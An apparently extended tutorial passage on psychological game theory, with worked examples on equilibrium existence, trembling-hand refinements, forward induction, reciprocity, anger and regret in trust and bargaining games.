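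- If t_S is below 1/2, lying pays Nina more than 0, so she lies and t_N is 0. Lying then pays Sam 1, so he lies as well and t_S is 0.
- If t_S is above 1/2, lying pays Nina less than 0, so she is honest and t_N is 1. Lying then pays Sam −1, so he is honest and t_S is 1.
- If t_S is exactly 1/2, Nina is indifferent. Sam is willing to randomise only if he is indifferent too, which requires t_N to be 1/2.

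The game therefore has three PSPEs: both players lie, both tell the truth, or each tells the truth half the time. Whoever answers gets 1 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the other two.

We would get the same three solutions if Nina and Sam chose simultaneously, and each got 1 from lying if the other also lied and −1 if the other did not. Several equilibria are unsurprising in a game with simultaneous choices, but here Nina and Sam never both act in one play, and whoever acts knows exactly what has happened.

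Because the states are linked, a policy that applies in one state can also affect behavior in the other. Suppose that only Sam has to pay a fine of 3 for lying. Lying now gives him at most 1 − 3 = −2, so he tells the truth. Nina's payoff from lying then falls to −1, so she tells the truth too. In an ordinary game, a change in the payoffs after tails could not affect what is optimal after heads.

*Whataboutism* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) uses a link of this kind to study offensive political speech. In its model, a publicly known state determines which of two rival camps can offend the other and how sensitive the occasion is. A member of that camp who speaks offensively, or later supports the offence, risks condemnation by the next speaker. Condemnation from his own camp always lowers his payoff by 1. Condemnation from the rival camp does the same unless he can point to an occasion, at least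 as sensitive, when someone from the critic's camp was offensive and nobody in that camp objected. His chance of finding such an occasion depends on how people behave in the other states.

Eliaz and Spiegler first solve the model without this defence, which lets them treat each state in isolation. They find a unique SPE, in which some people in every state refrain from offensive speech. When they add the defence, strategies must still be optimal at each history, "exactly as in conventional SPE", but payoffs now depend on the whole ex-ante profile. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone is offensive and nobody objects to their own side, because the defence then never fails. For some parameter values there are also equilibria with more restraint.

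The model's structure provides a substitute for the missing starting point. Since the defence may cite only occasions that are at least as sensitive, behaviour in the most sensitive states does not depend on any other states. Eliaz and Spiegler solve those first and work down to the less sensitive ones. Their induction therefore follows the order of sensitivity, which is unrelated to the order of moves. The top level has two states, one for each camp, which they have to solve together.

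### Choices that play never reaches

Nina and Sam both answer some of the time, so anyone who watched many rounds could learn how often each tells the truth. In the trust game, however, an observer could not distinguish the PSPE with α = 0 from the one with α = 2/5, because in each Ann declines and both players get 1.

This difference would matter if circumstances changed. If Ann's payoff from declining fell from 1 to 0.6, for example, Bob's comparison of sharing and grabbing would stay the same, so α could still be 0 or 2/5. Ann would still decline if α were 0, but if it were 2/5, she would expect 0.8 from trusting Bob and would now do so. We could not have predicted which would happen, even from a complete record of past play. If Bob cared only about money, we could predict that Ann would still decline, because he would certainly grab.

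The players' payoffs are the same in the two equilibria where Ann declines, but two profiles with the same outcome can give different payoffs. In the 2005 working version of their paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a game about regret in which Ann goes left or right and Bob then responds. She gets 1 if his response is good for her. If it is bad, she gets minus the probability that he would have responded well on the other side. Suppose that in two profiles she goes left and he responds badly, both with certainty. She gets 0 in the profile where he would also have responded badly on the right, because she has nothing to regret, and −1 in the profile where he would have responded well there.

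In ordinary games, an unused plan can matter only by affecting whether a deviation is attractive. Bob's plan for the right-hand side could make Ann wish to go right, but it could not change her payoff on the left. In the regret game, it affects both her wish to go right and her payoff on the left. Ordinary theory can treat two beliefs about a player as interchangeable if they give every outcome the same probability, whatever the others do, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg warn that such beliefs may give different utilities in a psychological game. A modeller therefore has to specify the whole strategy profile, because the probabilities of the terminal histories may not be enough to calculate the payoffs.

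Expectations also change the value of having more options. In an ordinary game with only one decision-maker, an extra option can't make him worse off, because he can ignore it. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, analyses two puzzles in which an extra option does harm. In the hangman's paradox, an executioner suffers from being able to change his mind, because this changes what the prisoner expects. In the usual telling of Newcomb's paradox, a man can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A being that predicts his choice puts a million dollars in the closed box if it expects him to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

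If the man's only option is to take the closed box, the predictor expects him to take it and he gets the million. If he can also take both boxes, he does so in the only PSPE, because both are worth a thousand dollars more than the closed box alone, whatever the predictor expected. The predictor expects this, so the man gets only a thousand dollars. Taking just the closed box would get him nothing, because it is already empty. Someone who thinks he should take one box would reject the assumption that the prediction stays fixed while he compares his options.

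## Does an equilibrium always exist?

GPS proved that every finite game has at least one PSPE if its payoffs are continuous in beliefs, meaning that a small change in beliefs changes the payoffs only a little. This needed proof because we find a PSPE by guessing a profile and checking whether it reproduces itself, and every guess might fail. GPS also proved existence for a sequential version of the concept, which covers games where players do not see every earlier move. Existence can fail for a stricter concept, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that GPS found games with continuous payoffs in which no psychological equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

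### A player who wants to be unpredictable

The existence result depends on allowing randomised strategies, even when only one person has a choice to make. Suppose Iris is going to a party in red or green and wants to surprise her friends. Her payoff is 1 minus the probability they gave to the colour she wears. If they expect red with probability *p*, she gets 1 − *p* from red and *p* from green. She therefore wears red for certain if *p* is below 1/2 and green for certain if *p* is above 1/2, and her friends' expectation is wrong in either case. In the only equilibrium, *p* = 1/2 and she wears each colour with probability 1/2. Both colours then give her a payoff of 1/2.

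In an ordinary finite game with a single decision-maker, some action has the highest payoff, so an equilibrium without randomisation always exists. Iris has no such action because the better colour is always the one her friends think less likely. With *n* colours, she would have to wear each with probability 1/n.

If the probability of one half is only her friends' belief, as in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's version, Iris need not toss a coin. She may have chosen her dress a week ago, as long as her friends have no idea which one it is.

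*Psychological Nash Equilibria under Ambiguity* (De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello, 2021) gives a less extreme example. Anne decides whether to accept a dinner invitation from John. If she thinks he expects her to accept with probability *q*, her payoff is 3 + *q* from accepting and 2 + 3*q* from declining. Accepting is better when *q* is below one half and declining is better when *q* is above one half, so in the only equilibrium she accepts with probability one half.

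They then suppose that Anne knows John's expectation only to within a margin ε and judges her options by the worst case. Both payoffs rise with *q*, so the worst case is the lowest *q* she considers possible. She is indifferent when that value is 1/2, so she now accepts with probability 1/2 + ε. An equilibrium still exists, and De Marco and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the range of beliefs a player considers possible changes continuously with the strategy profile and some technical conditions are met.

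Under own-plan dependence, a player may have to be uncertain about what she herself will do. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Bob has two decision points, and his payoff at each depends on what he plans to do at the other. If he plans to go left at the second point, he prefers left at the first (3 against 2). But if he plans left at the first, he prefers right at the second (1 against 0). Planning right at the second makes right better at the first (2 against 1), and planning right at the first makes left better at the second (3 against 1). No definite plan is therefore optimal at both points. In the only solution, Bob believes he will go left with probability 2/3 at the first point and 1/2 at the second.

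### How the proof works

Battigalli and Dufwenberg sketch a proof that also covers payoffs that depend on updated beliefs. For the payoffs that GPS assumed, it runs as follows:

1. Require every action at every history to have at least some small probability ε, so that play can reach every history.
2. Take any profile σ that meets this requirement, put the beliefs it makes correct into the payoffs, and look at the resulting fixed-belief game. At each history, find the actions that are best for the player who moves, assuming that play otherwise follows σ. A best response gives every inferior action exactly the minimum probability and divides the rest among the best actions in any way.
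3. Use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find a profile that is a best response to itself.
4. Repeat this with smaller and smaller values of ε. A profile of a finite game is a finite list of probabilities, so we can pick out a sequence of these solutions that converges to some profile σ*.
5. Check σ* at every history. If an action were worse than another by some margin under σ*, continuity would make it worse under all profiles close enough to σ* as well. It would have only the minimum probability in those profiles, and therefore probability zero in σ*.
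6. Apply the one-shot deviation principle. Since σ* uses only optimal actions at every history, it is an SPE of its own fixed-belief game, and so a PSPE.

Kakutani's theorem concerns a rule that assigns a set of points to each point of a closed, bounded and convex region, such as the set of profiles in step 2. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Under the theorem, some point belongs to the set assigned to it if the assigned sets are non-empty, closed and convex, and the limit of a sequence of best responses is a best response to the limiting profile.

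Step 2 keeps the set of best responses convex by fixing beliefs before looking for a best response. With beliefs fixed, the payoff is linear in the probabilities a player chooses at a given history, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. If expectations moved with the player's choice, the payoff in the bravery game would not be linear in *p*.

The trust game with guilt illustrates these steps. With a minimum probability of 0.01, step 3 has three solutions: Bob shares with probability 0.01, 0.4 or 0.99. Ann trusts him with probability 0.01 in the first two and 0.99 in the third. As the minimum goes to zero, these solutions converge to the game's three PSPEs. None of them is close to the psychological Nash equilibrium in which Ann declines and Bob would share a quarter of the time. Because of the minimum, Ann trusts Bob with positive probability, so his plan affects his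 expected payoff, and in that profile he would rather grab as often as the minimum allows.

When players see all earlier moves, one could leave out the minimum and apply Kakutani's theorem to the choices at each history, because σ specifies what happens after *h* even if play never reaches *h*. The minimum is more useful when a player cannot tell which of several histories has occurred and has to judge how likely each one is, because Bayes' rule is undefined if they all had probability zero.

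### Payoffs that jump

Continuity matters in step 5. Suppose a player chooses between A and B, and B always pays 0. A pays 1 unless everyone was certain that she would choose A, in which case it pays −1. If the others give A any probability below 1, she chooses A for certain, so their belief was wrong. If they are certain of A, she chooses B, and their belief is wrong again. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if she can randomise, because no probability of A is optimal for her when the others expect that probability.

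The first three steps of the proof still work. With a minimum probability of ε on each action, she chooses A with probability 1 − ε. Because nobody is certain that she will choose A, its payoff is 1 and it is the better action. The proof fails in the limit, where A has probability 1 and its payoff drops to −1. A is the better action in every profile of the sequence but not in the profile they converge to.

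If the drop is steep but continuous, an equilibrium exists again. For example, let A's payoff fall linearly from 1 to −1 as its expected probability rises from 0.99 to 1. At 0.995 both actions have a payoff of 0, so she is willing to choose A with that probability. Whether an equilibrium exists can therefore depend on whether the modeller writes "certain" or "nearly certain" into the payoffs, although people's feelings are unlikely to be so precise. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If A's payoff were 1/2 when everyone was certain she would choose it, the payoff would still jump, but choosing A for certain would be an equilibrium.

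Bjorndahl and colleagues give a similar example without an equilibrium. They also show, in another game, that existence can depend on what the players know about each other. A player gets 1 if her opponent gave zero probability to her action, and 0 otherwise. She has two possible types and cannot randomize. If her opponent always knows her type, he knows what she intends, so she would always rather do something else and there is no equilibrium. But if each type is sure that he mistakes her for the other type, one can choose *a* and the other *b*, and each is sure of surprising him. GPS would not allow this solution because they require the players' beliefs to be correct.

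### When strategies tremble but beliefs do not

Selten's trembling-hand perfection requires a strategy to remain optimal when there is a small chance that the other players do something they did not intend. Every finite ordinary game has an equilibrium that satisfies this requirement. GPS applied it to the fixed-belief game. As De Marco and colleagues describe it, this procedure perturbs the strategies as in Selten's theory but keeps the belief hierarchies that are correct when no one makes a mistake.

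Adding a host to Iris's party shows how this rules out every psychological subgame perfect equilibrium. The host pours red wine and always prefers pouring it carefully to spilling it on her. If he pours carefully, her payoffs are the same as before. If he spills, her payoff is 1 in a red dress, which hides the stain, and 0 in a green one. All these payoffs are continuous. The host never chooses to spill, so in the only psychological Nash equilibrium her friends expect red with probability one half.

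Now suppose the host might slip with probability 0.01, while Iris's friends' expectation stays at one half. Wearing red gives Iris an expected payoff of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505, and wearing green gives her 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. She strictly prefers red, so wearing each colour half the time is no longer optimal. The same is true for any chance of a slip, however small. Since wearing each colour half the time was the only equilibrium, the game has no trembling-hand perfect psychological equilibrium.

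In the existence proof, beliefs change with the strategies. If the host slips 1% of the time and the expectation of Iris's friends can adjust, Iris is indifferent when they expect red with a probability p of about 0.505, which solves 0.99(1 − p) + 0.01 = 0.99p. As the chance of a slip goes to zero, p returns to one half. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reconcile their existence theorem with GPS's negative result by pointing out that their own proof perturbs both strategies and beliefs, while GPS perturb only the strategies.

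Step 3 can fail under the stricter test. For any fixed expectation, the resulting ordinary game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, but that equilibrium must also reproduce the expectation. If Iris's friends expect red with a probability of at most one half, her only perfect response is to wear red for certain, and if they expect it with a higher probability, her only perfect response is to wear green for certain. Neither response reproduces the expectation. With ordinary best responses, Iris may mix the colours in any proportion when the expectation is exactly one half, so an even mix reproduces it. The stricter test allows only red at that point. The limit of a sequence of perfect responses therefore need not be a perfect response, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

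Kolpin (1992), in *Equilibrium refinement in psychological games*, took a different approach, in which players choose their beliefs. If a belief is a choice, it is natural to let it tremble too, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg credit Kolpin with a point related to theirs. It seems more reasonable to perturb both strategies and beliefs. If players can slip, people who know the game should expect it, so Iris's friends have no reason to ignore the stained dress.

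### The executioner's dilemma

Even when an equilibrium exists, it may prevent the player from achieving his goal. In the hangman's paradox, Geanakoplos asks on which day an executioner would hang a prisoner if he wanted to surprise him as much as possible. The difficulty already arises when the hanging must take place on Monday or Tuesday and the executioner's payoff is 1 minus the probability that the prisoner, on waking on the day of the hanging, gives to being hanged that day.

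A prisoner who is still alive on Tuesday knows the hanging will be that day, so a Tuesday hanging gives the executioner a payoff of 0. If the prisoner expects a Monday hanging with probability *h*, a hanging then gives a payoff of 1 − *h*. Whenever *h* is below 1, the executioner prefers Monday and chooses it with certainty, so the prisoner should have been certain of it. The only PSPE therefore has *h* = 1, and the hanging is no surprise. With more days, the same reasoning works backward from the last day, and the hanging takes place on the first.

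The executioner would do better if he could bind himself to a coin toss. Half the time he would hang the prisoner on Monday, with a surprise of 1/2, and otherwise on Tuesday, with none, for an average of 1/4. But if the coin came up Tuesday, he would want to ignore it, because waiting gives him 0 and hanging the prisoner on Monday gives him 1/2. Geanakoplos explains that he cannot surprise the prisoner because he cannot commit in advance to a random schedule.

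This depends on when we measure the surprise. If it depended on the probability the prisoner assigned to each day when asked before Monday, the two days would be just like Iris's two colours. The executioner could then choose each day with probability one half and get 1/2 without commitment.

### Games without a last period

If a game can go on forever, a profile is an infinite list of probabilities, and the version of Kakutani's theorem for finite lists no longer applies. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem extends it to infinite-dimensional spaces. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) shows that, in a class of ordinary games, the set of strategies is compact (roughly, every sequence has a limit point within the set) and expected payoffs are jointly continuous in everyone's strategies. It then uses the extended theorem to prove that these games have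 Nash equilibria. Proving that some profile is optimal at every history requires further work.

Another method is to cut the game off after *n* periods, find an equilibrium of each shortened game, and let *n* grow. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) does this for an ordinary game with finitely many actions at each step. Such a game has countably many finite histories, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges at every history. Players discount the future and payoffs in each period are bounded, so events far enough ahead have almost no effect on what is optimal now, and the limiting strategies are therefore optimal in the full game.

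In a psychological game, discounting the material payoffs is not enough, because expectations about the distant future must also have little effect on payoffs. Suppose a smoker can quit on any day, and her payoff depends on how likely her friends thought it was that she would ever quit. Consider a sequence of strategy profiles in which she quits on day *n* in the *n*th profile, so her friends are always certain that she will quit. The probability that she quits on any given day is zero in all later profiles, so in the limit she never quits, and her friends' probability jumps from 1 to 0. If her payoff instead depended on an expected value that gave quitting on day *n* a weight of 0.9ⁿ, that value would shrink to zero along the sequence, with no jump in the limit.

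## Should payoffs depend on beliefs held at the start or at the moment of choice?

GPS let payoffs depend only on initial beliefs, so in the trust game, Bob's guilt depends on what he thought at the start about Ann's expectations. But by the time he chooses, Ann has trusted him, and he may have learned something from that about what she expects.

Suppose Bob initially sees two possibilities. With probability 0.3, Ann thinks he would share with probability 0.8, and she will trust him. With probability 0.7, she thinks he would share with probability 0.1, and she will decline. His initial estimate of α is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Once Ann trusts him, his estimate rises to 0.8. With the payoffs from the earlier versions of the game, this gives:

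| Bob's motive | Estimate of α | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from grabbing | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Initial, 0.31 | 2 | 2.45 | Grab |
| Guilt | Updated, 0.8 | 2 | 0 | Share |
| Reciprocity | Initial, 0.31 | 3.59 | 2.41 | Share |
| Reciprocity | Updated, 0.8 | 2.93 | 3.07 | Grab |

Updating his beliefs reverses Bob's choice in both cases, but in opposite directions. If Bob thinks Ann expects a lot, he feels guiltier about grabbing, but he also sees her trust as less generous.

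In a PSPE of this game, Bob knows α from the start, so Ann's move cannot change his estimate. In this game, the choice between initial and updated beliefs matters only if players are unsure what others believe. It matters even in equilibrium if a player cares about what others will conclude from her action.

### What the original framework leaves out

Battigalli and Dufwenberg find the GPS framework too narrow in four respects. It leaves out updated beliefs, such as Bob's revised estimate of α.

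It also leaves out the beliefs of other players. Hal, a doctor, has found that Gwen is seriously ill, and he cares about her anxiety as well as her health. The most suitable treatment would reveal how ill she is, so he may hesitate to prescribe it. His payoff depends on what Gwen believes, which he can only estimate. We can model guilt by putting either α or Bob's updated estimate of α in his payoff. Either way, he has to estimate α when he chooses, and his expected payoff is the same. Using α makes it clearer that Bob cares about a belief Ann held at the start, and that only his information about it changes.

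In the GPS framework, plans affect payoffs only through the terminal history they lead to. Suppose Ann can throw away her money after Bob shares. If she plans to keep it, she expects 2α from trusting him, and he disappoints her by grabbing. If she plans to throw it away, she expects nothing, so he can grab without disappointing her. The terminal history is (Trust, Grab) in both cases, but Bob's payoff should be 4 − 5α in the first and 4 in the second.

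Finally, GPS study only equilibria, in which everyone's beliefs are correct. If Ann and Bob are strangers who play the trust game once, it is unclear how they would come to share one of its three equilibrium expectations. They may still work out something about each other from the payoffs and what they see.

### A belief for every history

To allow for updating, Battigalli and Dufwenberg give each player a conditional belief system, with a separate belief for every history, including those she initially considers impossible. At each history she must be certain that it has occurred. Her beliefs must also obey the chain rule. If *h′* comes after *h*, and *E* is an event that can happen only if play reaches *h′*, then

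μ(E | h) = μ(E | h′) · μ(h′ | h).

In the example above, let *E* be the event that Ann trusts Bob and thinks he would share with probability 0.8. Bob initially gives both *E* and Trust a probability of 0.3, so after Trust he must give *E* a probability of 1. His initial beliefs determine his later ones in this way whenever he initially gave Trust positive probability. But if he was certain that Ann would decline, the rule reduces to 0 = μ(E | Trust) · 0, which is true whatever he believes after Trust, so his initial beliefs don't determine what he thinks if she surprises him.

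These beliefs cover the other players' strategies and also their conditional belief systems, so they form a hierarchy at every history. A psychological sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy profile σ and a belief system for each player that satisfy three conditions:

1. At every history, the players' beliefs about one another's actions are those that σ implies.
2. At every history, each player is certain of the others' true belief systems.
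3. Every action to which σ gives positive probability is optimal at its history, given the beliefs held there.

Conditions 1 and 2 together are called consistency, and condition 3 is sequential rationality. If payoffs depend only on how the game ends and on beliefs, we can still check σ with a fixed-belief game. Unlike in a PSPE, the payoff at a terminal history may depend on the beliefs held at that history. If payoffs depend only on initial beliefs, this concept coincides with PSPE.

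### What Ann reveals by trusting Bob

In the trust game with guilt, Ann gets 1 from declining and expects 2α from trusting Bob, so if she is rational, she trusts him only if α is at least 1/2. Bob can work this out, so when she trusts him, he concludes that α is at least 1/2. For Bob, grabbing is then worth at most 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and sharing is worth 2, so he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she is sure that he will share, and she trusts him.

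Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this argument psychological forward induction and take it from earlier work by Dufwenberg. It selects the PSPE with trust and rules out both equilibria in which Ann declines. It requires Bob to keep believing that Ann is rational even if he had been certain that she would decline.

The argument also requires strong guilt. If α is at least 1/2 and guilt sensitivity is γ, grabbing is worth at most 4 − γ, which is below 2 only if γ is above 2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that weaker guilt can be enough if Ann has several ways to trust Bob. Suppose she can split 2 equally with him, or invest it in a small project that yields 3 or a large one that yields 4. If she invests, Bob decides whether to share the proceeds equally or take everything. With γ = 1.6, he prefers to share if Ann expected him to with probability above 1/1.6 = 0.625.

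If the large project were the only one, Ann would choose it as long as she thought Bob would share with probability at least 1/2, which is not enough to ensure he does. The small project gives her only 1.5 if he shares, so she chooses it only if she expects sharing with probability at least 2/3. This is above 0.625, so Bob would share, and Ann can count on 1.5 from the small project. She therefore chooses the large one only if she expects at least 1.5 from it too, which means she expects Bob to share with probability at least 0.75. He would share again, so she chooses the large project and each gets 2. The argument depends on the small project being available, even though Ann never chooses it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that with *L* evenly spaced projects, the same result holds for any γ above 1 + 1/L.

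Forward induction is less helpful when Bob cares about reciprocity. At the sensitivity of 4/3 used above, he shares if his estimate of α is below 3/4 and grabs if it is above. We cannot predict which he will do just from learning that α is at least 1/2.

### Surprises as mistakes

Because of condition 2, psychological sequential equilibrium allows both equilibria in which Ann declines. In the one where Bob would grab, he is certain that α is 0, and he must remain certain even if Ann trusts him. If α is 0, trusting him is a bad choice for her, so he has to regard it as a slip rather than as evidence that she expected more of him than he had thought. At every history of every psychological sequential equilibrium, players keep their initial beliefs about what others believe.

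Battigalli and Dufwenberg give two reasons for the condition. Intelligent players can reproduce one another's reasoning, so they should arrive at correct beliefs about each other, and sequential equilibrium already treats unexpected moves as trembles. But they consider the condition questionable, especially when players care about intentions. For example, if Bob initially thinks Ann means to be unkind, he can keep thinking so after she does something unexpectedly generous, and respond unkindly.

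We might hope to keep the equilibrium concept and simply discard the equilibria that forward induction rules out. Another example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg shows that this can leave nothing. Two players choose at the same time, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, *v* | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 2, *v* | 2, 1 |
| Down | 0, *v* | 3, 1 |

The column player cares about how much the row player's action reveals. She estimates the probability that the row player gave to Left, and her payoff *v* is 4 times the difference between the estimate she would make after seeing Up and the one she would make after seeing Down. In equilibrium she knows this probability whichever action she sees, so *v* is 0. She chooses Right, and the row player chooses Down.

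But a rational row player chooses Up only if he gives Left a probability of at least 2/3, and Down only if he gives it at most 1/3. If the column player reasons this way, her two estimates differ by at least 1/3 and *v* is at least 4/3. She therefore chooses Left, and the row player, anticipating this, chooses Up. Forward induction thus rules out the only equilibrium outcome, whereas in almost all ordinary games it is compatible with at least one sequential equilibrium outcome.

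If Bob takes Ann's trust for a slip, it is also unclear how guilty he should feel. The payoff 4 − 5α measures her disappointment from the 2α she would expect after deciding to trust him, but if she planned to decline, she expected 1. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, separate plans from actions and measure disappointment from what Ann expected at the start, given her own plan. If Bob grabs after a slip, he disappoints her by 1, so with γ = 2.5 he gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. He would rather share, and if Ann knows this, she should not decline. Under this measure, the equilibria in which she declines disappear even though Bob's beliefs about her never change.

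### Reasoning without correct expectations

Rationalizability is a solution concept that describes what players might do if they are rational, believe that the others are rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on. It does not assume that their beliefs are correct. Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2020), in *Epistemic game theory without types structures*, develop a version for psychological games that incorporates forward induction. In this version, a player must keep believing that the others are rational as long as the others' actions are consistent with rationality.

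The procedure removes combinations of behaviour and beliefs in rounds. In the trust game with γ above 2, the first round removes the cases where Ann trusts Bob but expects less than 1 from doing so. The second removes the cases where Bob grabs, because he now knows that grabbing would disappoint her by at least 1. The third removes the cases where Ann declines. If γ is below 1, Bob grabs no matter what Ann expected, so she declines.

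The players may not know γ exactly. If they know only that it lies in a range that starts below 2 and ends above 1, every outcome of the game remains possible. For a sharper prediction, we have to assume something about Ann's beliefs about Bob's γ. In the 2019 paper, Battigalli and colleagues suppose that γ is either below 1 or above 2 and that Ann considers the higher value more likely. She then trusts Bob, but he shares only if his γ is the higher one, so Ann can make a reasonable choice and still lose her money.

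The procedure is practical because it assumes that payoffs depend on beliefs only up to some fixed level of the hierarchy. We then need a player's beliefs only up to the next level to decide whether her behaviour is optimal. Battigalli and Dufwenberg set no such limit in their original version, so they could not define the procedure as a simple elimination of bad replies.

Stephan Jagau and Andrés Perea also study common belief in rationality in psychological games. Battigalli and colleagues describe this work as covering games with simultaneous moves and payoffs that depend only on initial beliefs. No player in these games sees another's move before choosing, so Bob's kind of forward induction cannot arise.

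### Kindness and anger after an offer

Theories of reciprocity need updated beliefs because players judge intentions as the game goes on. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory of sequential reciprocity, a player's kindness is the amount she expects to give the other player minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given. This calculation excludes options that would hurt everyone. Otherwise, Ann could make any offer look kind by having a bomb she didn't set off. As in the trust game, each player maximises her money plus a sensitivity times the product of the two kindnesses.

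Suppose Ann proposes how to divide 10 between herself and Bob. A fair offer gives each of them 5. A greedy offer gives her 9 and Bob 1, but Bob can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If Ann is sure he would reject a greedy offer, she expects a fair offer to give him 5 and a greedy one to give him 0, so the greedy offer has a kindness of −2.5. Bob's kindness is 4.5 if he accepts and −4.5 if he rejects. With a sensitivity of θ, he gets 1 − 11.25θ from accepting and 11.25θ from rejecting, so he rejects if θ is above about 0.044.

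Now suppose Bob expects a fair offer. At the start, he doesn't expect his plan to reject a greedy one to lower Ann's payoff, so his kindness towards her is zero. After a greedy offer, the same plan lowers her payoff by 9. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore recalculate kindness at each history, which in general requires a separate utility function for each. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out in their survey that if Ann is also strongly reciprocal, she may make a greedy offer that she knows Bob will reject. She does this if she thinks he expects a greedy offer, because his plan to reject it is then unkind to her.

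Anger leads to a different prediction. In a model by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, a player's frustration is the amount by which the most she can now expect falls short of what she expected at the start. Nobody can be frustrated at the first move, so Ann maximises her expected money and never makes a greedy offer she is sure Bob will reject. Bob can become frustrated, because a greedy offer leaves him with at most 1. In the simplest version of the model, his payoff is then his own money minus the product of θ, his frustration and Ann's money.

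### When a plan affects its own value

Bob's frustration depends on what he planned to do, because the plan affects how much he expected to get. Suppose θ is 1/16 and he thought fair and greedy offers were equally likely. If he planned to accept a greedy offer, he initially expected 3, so his frustration after one is 2. Accepting is then worth 1 − (1/16) × 2 × 9 = −0.125, and he would rather reject and get 0. If he planned to reject, he expected only 2.5, so his frustration is 1.5. Accepting is then worth about 0.16, and he would rather accept. The only plan he is willing to carry out is to accept a greedy offer with probability 5/9.

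Disappointment can have the opposite effect, so that a player is willing to carry out more than one plan. In a model from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, someone chooses between a sure amount and a bet that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. Let the sure amount be 0.6, and let each unit by which she falls short of what she expected cost her 2:

| Her plan | Payoff from the sure amount | Payoff from the bet |
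|---|---|---|
| Take the sure amount | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bet | −0.2 | 0 |

She will carry out whichever plan she has made, whether to take the sure amount or to bet. Planning to take the sure amount would leave her better off, but if she already expects the bet's average payoff of 1, settling for 0.6 would also disappoint her. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if a person is willing to carry it out once she expects to follow it.

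When a player moves more than once, own-plan dependence can also make her want to change her plan partway through, as in the longer trust game where Ann hated to get less than she expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg apply Robert Strotz's idea of consistent planning, which says that a player should take her own later choices as given when she makes her first one. Ann knows she would split the money if Bob let her choose, so she opts out and gets 0. If she could commit in advance to rewarding him, she would get 1.

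These problems do not arise if a player's payoff stays the same when only her own plan changes. Battigalli and colleagues call this own-plan independence and show in their 2019 paper that it makes ordinary methods of planning valid again. It holds for guilt towards others and for regret, but not for disappointment or anxiety.

### Regret and what players learn at the end

In *Regret in Games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) study regret, a motive that depends on beliefs at the end of the game. A player feels regret if, given what she knows by then, she thinks another strategy would have earned her more money. The size of her regret is the difference.

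Suppose she can take 1 for sure or a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Each unit of regret costs her 2. If she gambles and loses, she regrets not taking the sure 1, so the gamble is worth 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The value of the safe option depends on whether she will find out how the gamble would have gone:

| After choosing the safe option | Expected regret | Value of the safe option | Her choice |
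|---|---|---|---|
| She finds out | 0.6 | −0.2 | Gamble |
| She does not find out | 0.2 | 0.6 | Safe |

If she takes the safe payoff of 1 and then finds out how the gamble turned out, there is a 60% chance she will learn that she missed a payoff of 2. If she does not find out, she can only compare her 1 with the gamble's average of 1.2. In an ordinary game, what players learn after the last move has no effect on behaviour. A payoff that used the ex-ante probability of 0.6 throughout would also miss the difference between finding out and not finding out, and we would predict the safe choice in both cases.

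Battigalli and colleagues show that this information can also affect what other players do. Bob has a job offer from an agency and has asked for more time to decide, because he can probably get a better job elsewhere. If the agency refuses, he must accept or reject the offer before he knows whether he can. If he would later find out that there was a better job, he rejects the offer to avoid the regret. The agency would rather wait than lose him, so it gives him more time. If he would never find out, he accepts, so the agency refuses his request.

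Regret does not always change behaviour. When the player above learns the result of the gamble either way, she makes the same choice as someone who cares only about money. Battigalli and colleagues prove that this holds for a single player facing chance if regret lowers her payoff in proportion to its size, if she always learns everything at the end, and if neither her move nor the chance move can depend on the other.

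A modeller also has to specify how chance would have behaved after a different choice. The price of a share does not depend on whether a small investor buys it, so if she doesn't buy, she can still look up how she would have done. But if she stays away from a casino, she can't find out from later spins of the roulette wheel whether she would have won.

### When initial beliefs are enough

Initial beliefs are adequate if nothing that happens during play should change the belief a player cares about, or her estimate of it. This is true of Abi's tip, as long as she learns nothing about Ben's expectations during the ride.

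Ex-ante probabilities are also a good approximation when a player cares about the reputation of a large group. Suppose people judge a political camp by 200 past occasions, on 40 of which a member behaved offensively. One more offence raises the rate from 20% to 41/201, or about 20.4%. A member deciding what to say can therefore treat the camp's reputation as fixed, even though it depends on how all its members behave. Ex-ante probabilities suit Eliaz and Spiegler's model of offensive speech for this reason, since a speaker's defence there depends on how the critic's camp behaves across many situations.

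The same reasoning applies to a general norm in the sense of what people usually do, since a single violation is weak evidence about how everyone else behaves. But some norms concern what people *ought* to do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey describes a model in which people dislike departing from what others think is right. It notes that psychological games in their usual form do not cover this model, because the beliefs in those games are about what players will do.

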